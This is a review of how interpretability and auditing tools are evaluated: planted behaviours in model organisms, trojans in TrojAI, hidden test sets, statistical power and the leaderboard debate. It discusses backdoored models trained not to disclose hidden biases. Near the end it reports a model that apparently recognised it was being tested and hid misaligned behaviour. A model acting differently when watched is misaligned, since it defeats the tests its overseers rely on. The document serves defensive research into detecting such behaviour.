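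However, copying does not always hide a behaviour. Activation oracles did well on students whose teachers had no special training and simply followed an instruction to show the behaviour. Those students were a less fair test, because some revealed the behaviour in ordinary answers or showed it on unrelated prompts.

### Checking what else the training changed

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a planted model should also resemble the model it came from. Besides measuring how often the planted model shows the behaviour, with and without the intended trigger, they propose four checks. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no detectable change for the worse.

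| Property | Measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Planted model's accuracy divided by the original's, at most 1 |
| Conversation | A language model's ratings of chat answers on MT-Bench | Planted model's rating divided by the original's, at most 1 |
| Written reasoning | Share *d* of maths solutions that a judge attributes to the right model | 2(1 − *d*), at most 1 |
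| Activations | Share *d* of words from Patchscope that relate to the planted training | 1 − *d* |

For example, if a judge can tell the two models' reasoning apart 75 per cent of the time, the score is 0.5. A judge who guesses would be right half the time, giving a score of 1.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 Pando models that had each learned a rule for buying cars without explaining it. On average, the released models kept 86 per cent of the original model's conversation score but only 47 per cent of its written reasoning score. They then used DPO to train a new model on each of the 80 rules, requiring at least 95 per cent accuracy. The new models kept about 94 per cent of the original's conversation score and about 88 per cent of its written reasoning score.

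They ran nine of Pando's tools and baselines on both sets. The logit lens tended to improve most on models whose knowledge and conversation scores had recovered most. Together, changes in the four scores explained 25 per cent of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker relationship that depended on a few models. The other seven methods showed no relationship that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

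One example of improvement is a model whose rule depended mainly on a car's brand, with BMWs usually rejected. Across six rejected BMWs, the word "BMW" appeared among the logit lens's top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterwards. An investigator using the original readings usually guessed a rule based on price alone. With the new readings, the investigator's guess usually included the brand, and average accuracy rose from 56 to 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the effect, so it does not show how common such gains are.

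Simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage during training, which makes a simple comparison across the released models misleading. In that comparison, better general quality went with higher accuracy for six of the nine methods, but the correlations disappeared once the researchers accounted for how simple the rules were. One of the six was a baseline that showed the investigator only ten of the model's decisions, so the model's conversation skills could not have helped. Comparing two models with the same rule largely avoids the problem, and in that comparison the baseline's accuracy was unrelated to the changes in quality.

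### Harder with one tool, easier with another

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made models harder to read, while Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the original were easier to read with the logit lens. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues' study. Knowledge scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the logit lens revealed the behaviour.

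The two results can both be true because they concern different uses of the logit lens. The correlation is 0.76 when the lens is applied to the planted model's own activations. It is 0.16, which is compatible with no relationship, when the lens is applied to the difference between those activations and the earlier model's. Activation oracles showed no clear relationship either way.

A tool that reads differences can pick up anything the training disturbed, so it has less to find after gentler training. A tool that reads the model's own activations may need those activations to stay orderly. The submarine models fit this explanation. On differences, the logit lens gave relevant words a probability of 68.7 per cent after training on unmixed transcripts and 3.4 per cent after integrated DPO. On the models' own activations, the order was reversed, with 0.02 per cent after the transcripts and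 0.08 per cent after integrated DPO.

Those last figures are tiny, however, and Szablewski and colleagues regarded readings of this kind as no stronger than noise. Some of the words counted as relevant are also doubtful, such as "/sub" and "/nav", which may refer to submarines and navies but also occur in web page code. The correlation also depends heavily on the training method, since models trained with DPO had better knowledge scores and clearer readings than the others. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that an investigator would find a behaviour more easily in a better-preserved model. The retrained Pando models are stronger evidence, because that test measured whether an investigator could predict the model's decisions.

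The two studies also use "realism" in different senses. Integrated DPO imitates how a model might acquire a behaviour, while the four checks measure properties of the finished model. A model can pass the checks and still be an easy target for interpretability tools. The submarine models made by integrated and by unmixed DPO both scored close to the original on all four checks. When applied to differences, however, the logit lens gave relevant words six times as much probability in the unmixed model as in the integrated one.

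Results from a third set of models suggest that quality has no consistent relationship with readability. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a medical question-answering model based on Llama 3.1 8B, toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They kept 163 models that reliably showed their bias. In models with better conversation scores, the Jacobian lens tended to produce a larger number of relevant words for the race bias (a correlation of 0.29), but fewer for the gender (−0.40) and age (−0.49) biases.

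How useful the tools were also depended on the bias. Adding any of three white-box tools helped an AI auditor find the race bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. In one case, steering led a model to mention lithium, a drug that was not in the question. The auditor pursued this false lead and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

These medical models also complicate the advice about unrelated data. Mixing in chat data made their written reasoning easier to tell from the original's, partly because some models picked up the data's habit of using bullet points. Their activations had hardly any readable traces to begin with, so mixing had little to fix. Wang and colleagues recommend against it in general, and propose averaging the planted model's weights with the original's instead:

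$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\mathrm{original}} + q\,W_{\mathrm{planted}}$$

For one model with the age bias, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 kept the behaviour about as frequent and brought the model closer to the original on the checks. But Wang and colleagues warn that the checks are only proxies for realism, so builders who optimise for them could produce another Goodhart effect.

### What success on one kind of planted model means

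A tool tuned on models from one training method has been shown to find certain behaviours in models made that way. The result may depend on the behaviour, how often the model shows it, the base model and whether the investigator has an earlier version of the model for comparison. Testing more behaviours planted by the same method does not show how much the tool relies on traces of that method.

AuditBench's results may not extend to other models, because all its models share one base model and learned their behaviours from transcripts or documents. The extra training against disclosing these behaviours does not make them resemble behaviours that arose during normal training. A tool that succeeds on every AuditBench model could still fail on a model that learned the same behaviour from another model's answers.

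The existing evidence does not show how large that failure would be for the models that matter most, which are commercial models whose bad behaviour nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours, and even integrated DPO changed only one stage of training. Their results are still good evidence that the planting method can change a tool's score a great deal.

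## Private test sets, rotating tasks and harder targets

Each of the failures described so far has a possible remedy, but no single remedy deals with all of them.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test inputs | Tuning to particular examples | Tasks that are too narrow |
| New tasks every year | Tuning to particular tasks, leaked answers | Artificial targets |
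| Harder planted targets | Success through easy cues | Differences between planted and natural behaviour |
| Natural behaviour | Success that depends on planting | Causes that no experiment can check |
| Preregistration and full reporting | Selective reporting | Poorly chosen tasks |

### Hidden inputs in MIB

MIB has one track for circuits and another for causal variables, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

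For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues publish training data, validation data and one test set, and keep a second test set private. The two test sets for IOI, the name-completion task, have 1,000 sentences each, and the two for simple questions about colours have 50 each. The private IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only with the public names should score lower on them.

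Developers run their own tools on the public data and upload the result, such as an importance score for every connection. The organisers then test the resulting circuits on the private sentences. They measure each circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered prompt. *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component's signal replaced by one from the altered prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. The organisers test nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model's connections, and use the results to approximate two scores:

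$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here *C_k* is the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the connections. A higher CPR is better, and the ideal CMD is 0. Circuits with a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would have a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. A developer could therefore raise CPR by leaving out components that work against the right answer, but the circuit would resemble the full model less, which would worsen CMD.

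The existing methods that Mueller and colleagues tested as baselines mostly had similar scores on the public and private test sets. The main exception was CPR on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where the best baseline fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set. A difference between the public and private sets or an error in the evaluation seems a more likely cause than tuning on the public set, which is unlikely because these were baselines and several of them dropped together.

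### The MIB shared task

In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition based on MIB, and four teams submitted ten methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner in the circuit track because the best method depended on which score was used. A method that averages importance scores from four other methods did best on CPR. Another method, which discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples of the training data, did especially well on CMD.

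The track covers 11 combinations of task and model, but the averaging method has results for only three and the discarding method for nine, possibly because of limited computing power. The leaderboard recalculates each method's average when a visitor selects particular tasks or models. This helps with incomplete entries, but it also lets developers quote the average for whichever selection favours their method.

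Arad and colleagues describe all the submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, which is too generous. On the colour questions with Llama 3.1, the discarding method had a worse CMD (0.45) than the best baseline (0.09). Some of the reported gains may also be too large. Arad and colleagues label all scores in their results tables as private, but the baseline scores match the public ones published by Mueller and colleagues. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, for example, the tables list a CPR of 2.43 for the averaging method and 2.30 for the best baseline. That baseline's private score was 2.39, so the lead may be 0.04 instead of 0.13.

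Only one team entered the causal variable track. The organisers test a proposed location for a variable by copying its value from one prompt to another and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The team's methods use non-linear functions to find the variable. In Llama 3.1, when the variable was a city's country, the methods produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time on average, against 58 per cent for the best baseline.

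Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions might find almost any variable, including one that the model does not contain. Private test sentences would not reveal this, because the function would work on new sentences too. It is also unclear whether these gains were checked on a private test set, because the city questions come from RAVEL, and MIB's published data sizes list only one test set for RAVEL.

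### When the organiser has to run the tool

MIB can hide its test sentences because a circuit found on public sentences can be tested on new ones. Auditing games are harder to keep private because a white-box tool needs the planted model's weights. An organiser who publishes the weights can hide only the answer. If the organiser also says whether each guess is right, a developer with 20 plausible guesses and unlimited submissions can try them all without using a tool. Once the answer is revealed, the organiser cannot reuse it.

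The alternative is to keep the model private and run each developer's tool on it. The US intelligence research agency IARPA did this in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated rounds of testing on data withheld from developers, with a public leaderboard hosted by the US standards agency NIST. The programme was large, with test and evaluation teams from four organisations.

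A smaller competition, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), started in 2026. Developers enter tools that predict whether a model that has solved a hard mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes slightly. The organisers run each tool offline on 30 secret problems and at least eight models, about 240 test cases in all. Each tool gets up to an hour per problem on eight graphics processors, so one submission could use 240 processor-hours if that limit covers all the models tested on a problem. The results workshop is due on 11 December 2026.

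The competition allows black-box signals, so it can also show whether looking inside the model adds anything. In a preliminary test on one model, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, a probe reached 58.4 per cent (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence reached 69.2 per cent (±10.1 points). These margins are too wide to rank the two with much certainty.

The leaderboard shows scores on the private test set in real time, so developers can tune to those scores without seeing the problems. Limits on submissions reduce this risk. Hiding the final scores, as Kaggle does, or using the Ladder, which reports only clear improvements, would reduce it further.

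The 240 cases also share 30 problems, so they contain less information than 240 unrelated cases. For a tool with 70 per cent accuracy, the standard error would be 3 points if all the cases were independent, but 8.4 points if every model gave the same result on a given problem. The actual standard error is probably between these two values. Štefánik and colleagues plan to estimate uncertainty by resampling test cases, but resampling whole problems would be safer.

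Testing on private models also favours automated tools. An organiser can run a program in a sealed container, but if a method relies on an expert's judgement of SAE latents, the expert would have to work under supervision.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

A private suite still needs enough tasks to tell tools apart. Suppose researchers test two tools on the same tasks, and the measured difference between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average difference of 10 points with the usual 5 per cent significance test. The number of independent tasks they need is

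$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 30}{10}\right)^2 \approx 71$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Having to estimate the standard deviation adds about two tasks. Halving the difference to be detected to 5 points would quadruple the number of tasks needed, to about 283.

With only 14 tasks, as many as AuditBench has behaviours, the standard error would be 8 points, so a difference would have to reach about 16 points to count as significant. Researchers would detect the 10-point difference less than a quarter of the time, and would overestimate it whenever they did. If journals and blogs reported only significant results, readers would see an advantage at least one and a half times its true size.

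More attempts on the same tasks reduce the effect of luck but not the real variation between tasks. Suppose the 30-point figure comes from 16 independent attempts per tool on each task, and both tools succeed about half the time. Luck then accounts for a standard deviation of about 18 points, which leaves about 24 points of real variation between tasks.

| Attempts per tool on each task | Tasks needed | Total attempts |
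|---|---|---|
| 1 | 439 | 878 |
| 4 | 145 | 1,160 |
| 16 | 71 | 2,272 |
| Unlimited | 47 | Unlimited |

Planted models take a lot of resources to build, so it makes more sense to make many attempts on fewer models. If new tasks were easy to build, the best plan would be to try each one once. At least 47 models are needed, however many attempts are made on each.

### New tasks every year

Mainstream machine learning already has tests that change regularly. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), which supplies the models for the interpretability challenge, is a yearly competition on problems that the competing systems have not seen. According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, more than 4,000 teams have taken part, and this year's prizes total $2.2 million. Developers can practise on old problems, but a system that only memorises those will not do well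 on new ones.

Štefánik and colleagues also have an easier way to renew problems. Mathematicians write a solution as a short program, which can calculate the answer for new numbers. In one geometry problem, the solver must find the length of a segment from the three sides of a triangle, so the organisers can produce as many variants as they want by changing the sides. These variants prevent a model from reusing a memorised answer, but a developer could still tune a tool to the same kinds of change.

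Planted models have no such shortcut, because an investigator who knows the behaviour can recognise it in a rebuilt model. A yearly auditing competition that could detect a 10-point difference would therefore need about 71 new behaviours. They would have to be quite different from each other, since 71 kinds of flattery would provide little more information than one. AuditBench's methods give a rough idea of the work involved:

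- **Candidate models:** Seven of 13 models passed Kane and colleagues' screening. At that rate, organisers would have to make about 132 models to get 71 good ones.
- **Training data:** AuditBench used 40,000 invented documents for each behaviour. Planting all 71 behaviours this way would take 2.8 million documents, or 5.3 million including the failed candidates.
- **Investigations:** With 16 attempts per model, comparing two tools would take 2,272 investigations. Testing 13 configurations, as AuditBench did, would take 14,768.
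- **Variety:** Organisers would need several planting methods, because the method can change which tool succeeds.

Language models could write most of the documents and conduct the investigations. It might be harder to think of 71 new and realistic behaviours every year and keep them secret from tool developers.

New tasks also make it hard to compare scores between years. If the best tool finds 40 per cent of the behaviours one year and 50 per cent the next, it may have improved or the new behaviours may be easier. Organisers could run the previous year's tools on the new models, or keep some tasks for several years. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a recurring contest for tools that try to prove properties of neural networks, appears to keep some tasks, as its results include a set labelled "Safenlp 2024".

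An auditing competition could replace half its models each year, so it would need about 36 new behaviours a year instead of 71. The organisers would have to keep the answers for the remaining models secret for a second year and limit what the scores reveal about those answers.

### Targets that resist easy methods

Harder targets can show whether a tool depends on cues that real problems lack. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 12 trojans in image classifiers. Some respond to a small patch added to a picture, some to a change in its artistic style, and some to an ordinary object in the scene. A tool that looks for unusual patches could do well on the first group and fail on the third.

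In a later competition, developers tried to help people with no special training identify trojans in such classifiers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the entries set a new record on the benchmark, but that it was still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably. The record is evidence of progress on this benchmark, but it does not show that the tools were good enough to use.

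TrojAI shows how rankings can change as targets become harder. Detectors that look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights were fast and did best on small models, but were much less effective on large ones. Methods that reconstruct the trigger needed more computing power but were arguably the most successful, especially as models grew. Reese and colleagues also found that a detector built for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing. Tests on small image classifiers alone would not have revealed either limit.

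An organiser can also select targets on which simple methods fail, such as behaviours that a language model does not disclose when asked and does not show in its answers to general questions. But this selection can make the comparison between tools unfair. Suppose two equally good tools each have an even chance of finding any given behaviour. If the organiser discards every model on which tool A succeeded, tool A scores zero on the rest, while tool B still finds about half of the behaviours.

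Retesting tool A on the selected models would correct the part of this difference that came from luck. But if tool A's failures have a lasting cause, those models would still suit it badly. Organisers should therefore report how many models they discarded and also test tools on an unselected group. Otherwise readers might think that a white-box tool is generally better than prompting when it is better only on models chosen because prompting had failed.

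### Behaviour that nobody planted

Another option is to study mistakes and odd habits that models acquired in ordinary training, but nobody knows their true causes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring predictions about experiments instead of comparing explanations with an answer key.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 answers to each.
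2. Have an AI investigator look for unexpected behaviour in the answers.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have another AI judge how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code. In 26 of 30 answers, the model's explanation gave the range of the call "randomNum(10, 2)" as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The misleading names were evidently an important cause of the mistake.

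To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would substantially change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 points or less. The predictor either used the conversation alone or could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations.

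SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders (which describe activations in sentences) all failed to improve the predictions for either of the two main models studied. The result was the same with predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely explanation, though other ways of using the tools might work better.

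The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with planted behaviours, which often appear in the activations as something absent from the prompt. A tool can flag an unexpected mention of cakes without identifying which part of a prompt caused an answer. Karvonen and colleagues say all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, although SAEs gave little benefit in AuditBench.

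Tasks based on natural behaviour are also much cheaper to renew. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so 71 would cost about $71 to $142, before the researchers discard any with unclear results. Developers and AI predictors will eventually become familiar with the published claims, but the same procedure can generate new ones from new conversations.

The test has important limits. Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment, so predicting its result has little direct value. The test also excludes steering and other tools that change activations, because these could come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how accurate a perfect predictor could be, so the conversation alone may already reveal most of what is predictable. The behaviours all have causes that a prompt edit can isolate, whereas interpretability tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists.

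The predictor also judges hypotheses that someone else has proposed, whereas supporters of interpretability often value tools for suggesting new ones. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to show that such tools never suggest anything new, but they show that a test of discovery needs this baseline.

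Natural flaws can also complicate tests that use planted ones. TrojAI found that models sometimes learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass. If a detector flags a model with no planted trojan, the result counts as a false alarm even if the detector has found a real weakness. Organisers could check a sample of these alarms by testing whether the suspected trigger works.

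### Fixing the analysis in advance

None of these changes prevents a team from reporting only its best results. To address this, a team can preregister its evaluation by publishing a dated plan before seeing any test scores. The plan specifies the tool's version and settings, the tasks, the main score, the baselines and how much effort will go into tuning each baseline. The team can still explore the results afterwards, but readers can tell which comparisons it had planned.

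Planning one main comparison also reduces the number of tasks required. Suppose a study compares 12 tools with the same baseline and divides the 5 per cent error rate equally between them. Detecting a 10-point advantage for a given tool with 80 per cent power would then take 124 tasks instead of 71. A team with money for only 71 could name the most important comparison in advance and treat the other 11 as exploratory.

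Preregistration is least convincing for a fully public suite, because a team can run the test privately before writing its plan. It works better when the tasks are hidden or do not exist yet. The team could submit its finished tool and plan together, and the organiser could then create the tasks or reveal the hidden ones. The screening criteria that Kane and colleagues fixed in advance are a small-scale example.

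Full reporting means publishing the result for every planned task and marking failed runs and missing results. If a tool was too expensive to run on some tasks, readers can then compare it with other tools on the tasks they were all run on. Organisers can enforce full reporting more easily than journals can, by publishing the scores of every registered entry even if its developers would prefer to withdraw it.

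Štefánik and colleagues plan to report results separately for each model, for each type of change, and for old and new problems. They also require a technical report from every ranked team.

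## Arguments for and against leaderboards in interpretability research

Hidden tasks and full reporting can make scores more trustworthy, but researchers disagree about how much scores should guide interpretability research. Some want common benchmarks like those in mainstream machine learning. Others think the field is too young for them, or accept tasks only as a temporary check on whether an idea is useful.

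### A ranking and a shared test

A shared test is a set of tasks, data and scoring code that anyone can run on a new tool. A leaderboard ranks tools, usually by a single number. Many arguments about "benchmarks" apply to only one of these.

Suppose tool A scores 95 at detecting harmful requests and 60 at removing concepts, tool B scores 65 and 90, and tool C scores 85 and 80. Tool C tops the leaderboard because it has the best average, but A is better for someone who only needs to detect harmful requests, and B is better for someone who only needs to remove concepts. Readers need the individual scores, not just the ranking, to see this.

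SAEBench is mainly a shared test. Its announcement includes the line "Explore the Benchmark & Rankings", but Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine its scores into one. They also ask other researchers to contribute new evaluations, which would complicate an overall ranking because each one could change the order. MIB is closer to a leaderboard because it shows an average for each method.

### The case for common tests

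Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that interpretability has many methods but no agreed way to tell whether they succeed. They want to judge research partly by whether its findings lead people to useful decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They write that interpretability lacks the "forcing function" of mainstream machine learning, where new methods have to show gains on established benchmarks that have become more realistic over time.

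They also report that 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. One reviewer's opinion is weak evidence that a paper falls short, but these researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on that subject.

Shared tests make it harder to leave out a strong baseline. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability tools only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". AxBench included prompting and showed that a steering method can beat all its rivals and still be worse than simply asking the model. Orgad and colleagues report that Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. Casper also helped build the benchmark of trojans in image classifiers.

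Researchers can also use a shared test to find faults in its own scores. For the full release of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs trained on a language model with random weights. SAEs trained on the normal model generally scored much higher, except on TPP. The researchers caution that TPP scores from different models may not be comparable, because probes on the random model start with lower accuracy. The result was still an early reason to look more closely at TPP, and it required no new tasks.

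Researchers can also build on earlier work more easily when they can rerun its tests. Karvonen and colleagues reran their absorption test after improving how they trained one of the designs, and corrected their first result. In the discussion under the announcement, Adam Karvonen suggested that SAEs could be a good early target for automated research, because an AI agent could try an idea and get a numerical result. He was right, but the agents that later searched for better SAEs also showed that a score can improve without a clear benefit elsewhere.

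Finally, tests protect researchers from ideas that merely sound convincing. According to Nanda, the Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar text. After poor results on this and on unlearning, the team lowered the priority of SAE research. The team doubts it could have made this decision with any confidence without such tasks.

None of these benefits requires a ranking. A leaderboard may add publicity and competition, which could persuade more developers to run the tests, but it also gives them a stronger reason to tune their tools to the scores.

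### What scores can miss

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn of Anthropic argue that interpretability needs to rely more on direct observation than mature sciences do. They point out that biologists discovered cells long before anyone could use cell counts in medicine. A summary statistic also hides most of the data. Anscombe's quartet, for example, consists of four datasets that look very different when plotted but have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation.

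They are especially critical of papers that define a metric and measure it rigorously without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. They call this "a kind of Cargo-Cult Science" and give an example from their own team. Tanh regularisation, a change to the training of SAE-like dictionaries, looked promising in the summary statistics, but the team later inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

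This argument is strong against relying on reconstruction and sparsity, but weaker against tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a better detector is useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. Inspection can also mislead people. The latent for "mentions of living rooms" looked convincing until Kantamneni and colleagues tested it on French sentences.

Olah and Jermyn accept that researchers can easily fool themselves with qualitative work. They suggest trusting an observation when its pattern is too complex to be chance and cannot have come from the measurement or another source. Cells under a microscope meet this standard, but some saliency maps do not. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier, and much of their structure comes from the picture itself.

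They also argue that suites are limited as tools for discovery, because their makers can score only answers they already know. Similarly, an experiment can decide between two known explanations, but a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics.

#### Pressure towards what is easy to score

Orgad and colleagues support stricter evaluation, but some of their criteria would be hard to measure with an automatic suite. For example, an explanation for a doctor should help the doctor make better decisions, and testing that usually requires an experiment with people. An explanation can describe the model accurately and still be too hard to use. If reviewers looked only at automatic scores, developers would have little reason to make explanations easier to use.

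They also note that many studies of language models examine how a model predicts a single next token, while real users receive long answers. Single-token predictions are easier to control and score. A popular suite of such tasks could keep researchers working on them longer, whether or not it ranked the tools.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that a field cannot judge work by both understanding and measured results, because "the metric one eats the other". That could happen if metrics decide which papers get published, but it is not inevitable, because researchers can use a task to test an explanation, for instance by predicting what will happen when they change part of a model.

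#### Neglect of exploratory work

Interpretability researcher David Bau answered Nanda's proposals in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), using the history of Venetian glassmaking to defend research driven by curiosity. According to Orgad and colleagues, his position is that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful results. One commenter on Nanda's post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work.

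Orgad and colleagues give examples from AI that support Bau's view. Research on induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model architecture. Research describing MLPs as a kind of memory motivated later methods for editing the facts stored in a model. A suite that required immediate practical gains might have given both projects low scores.

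These successes were picked out afterwards, so they do not show how often exploratory work pays off. They also do not show that leaderboards would have prevented such work. According to Orgad and colleagues, papers can currently get published for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Nanda also suspects that interpretability has more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, though he finds the balance hard to judge. If they are right, more testing would correct an existing bias. It would become harmful if reviewers started rejecting exploratory papers for lacking a benchmark result.

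#### Early agreement on one kind of tool

A suite can also focus the field on tools that fit its format. SAEBench compares SAEs with other SAEs, so a developer can improve an SAE's ranking without learning whether another kind of tool would do the job better. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations whose goals range from solving particular safety problems to understanding a model completely. No single ranking could fairly compare work across all six.

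The field invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before SAEBench existed, when researchers used reconstruction at a given sparsity much like an informal leaderboard. Later tests against methods other than SAEs gave them reasons to reconsider that investment. The risk that a task suite leads researchers to agree on a method too early therefore depends largely on whether the suite allows other kinds of methods to be compared.

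#### Rankings finer than the noise

Suppose five SAEs have true SCR scores exactly 0.01 apart, and each measured score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.008. This is the reseed noise that Chanin measured with ten latents removed. The chance that two neighbours appear in the wrong order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.008\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.19$$

About three in five such tables of five SAEs would put at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Only the best and worst SAEs truly differ by more than 0.031, the smallest difference that single evaluations can reliably detect. An accurate table would show error margins and treat most of the five as tied. The same test could still reliably detect a much larger difference, so the problem is with ranking SAEs whose scores are this close.

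The objections therefore call for different changes:

| Objection | Does it affect a shared test without a ranking? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides differences between tasks | No | Show every score |
| The order is finer than the noise | No, if readers see the uncertainty | Report ties and error margins |
| The suite favours what is easy to score | Yes | Add other tasks and studies with people |
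| The suite admits only one kind of tool | Yes | Include outside baselines |
| Reviewers undervalue exploratory work | Yes, if they require a score | Judge such work by other standards |

### Tasks as temporary checks

The Google DeepMind team takes a middle position. Nanda calls proxy tasks essential for measuring progress, but describes them as tools that can stop working, not as benchmarks "to blindly optimise". A researcher first names the real goal, then chooses a task that can be done with today's models. The task is good if success on it would make the researcher believe the goal was closer.

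A lie detector might recognise only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. Nanda advises researchers to keep looking for gaps like this and to change the task when it no longer measures progress toward the goal.

How a researcher found a solution can matter as much as its score. Nanda discusses a study in which steering changed whether a model said "I don't know". Many methods can find a direction that does this, but the team considered its result interesting because an SAE had revealed the direction in a search that made no reference to refusing to answer. On a leaderboard for changing such answers, a direction optimised for that purpose that worked equally well would earn the same score.

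Nanda also lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, before they try to show that their insight helps with some task. The task can be as simple as a prediction about an experiment, and researchers may choose it after they have the insight.

Choosing the task after finding an insight makes selective reporting easier. If a useless insight had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help on each of 20 independent tasks, it would appear to help on at least one 64 per cent of the time. Researchers could reduce this risk by reporting every task they tried and confirming the result on a new one. Temporary tasks also make it harder to compare teams, since each team may choose different tasks and baselines. A shared test would make comparison easier, even if researchers used it only at the end of a project.

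According to Nanda, Jack Lindsey, who has an interpretability team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for final validation but not very helpful during the research. In one project, Anthropic's usual tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda notes that the direction might have contained concepts related to misalignment, though he thinks this unlikely.

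In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented case studies from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked them with independent methods. They also reported that AI investigators using natural language autoencoders beat baselines on an automated auditing benchmark. But this kind of tool did not improve predictions when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later tested it on behaviour that nobody had planted. A ranking based on either test alone would have been misleading about the tool.

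### Whether suites have helped the field

If researchers switched tools after a suite appeared, and the new tools also worked better on problems outside the suite, that would be good evidence that the suite helped. Evidence of harm would be scores that rose without better performance on outside problems, or a decline in valuable work that the suite could not score. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study that tests for these effects.

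Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs is the clearest case of experimental results changing a research decision. It supports using practical tasks, but the team relied largely on its own experiments rather than a public leaderboard. The decision also does not prove that the team's later work was more valuable. Nanda still regards SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering things that researchers were not looking for.

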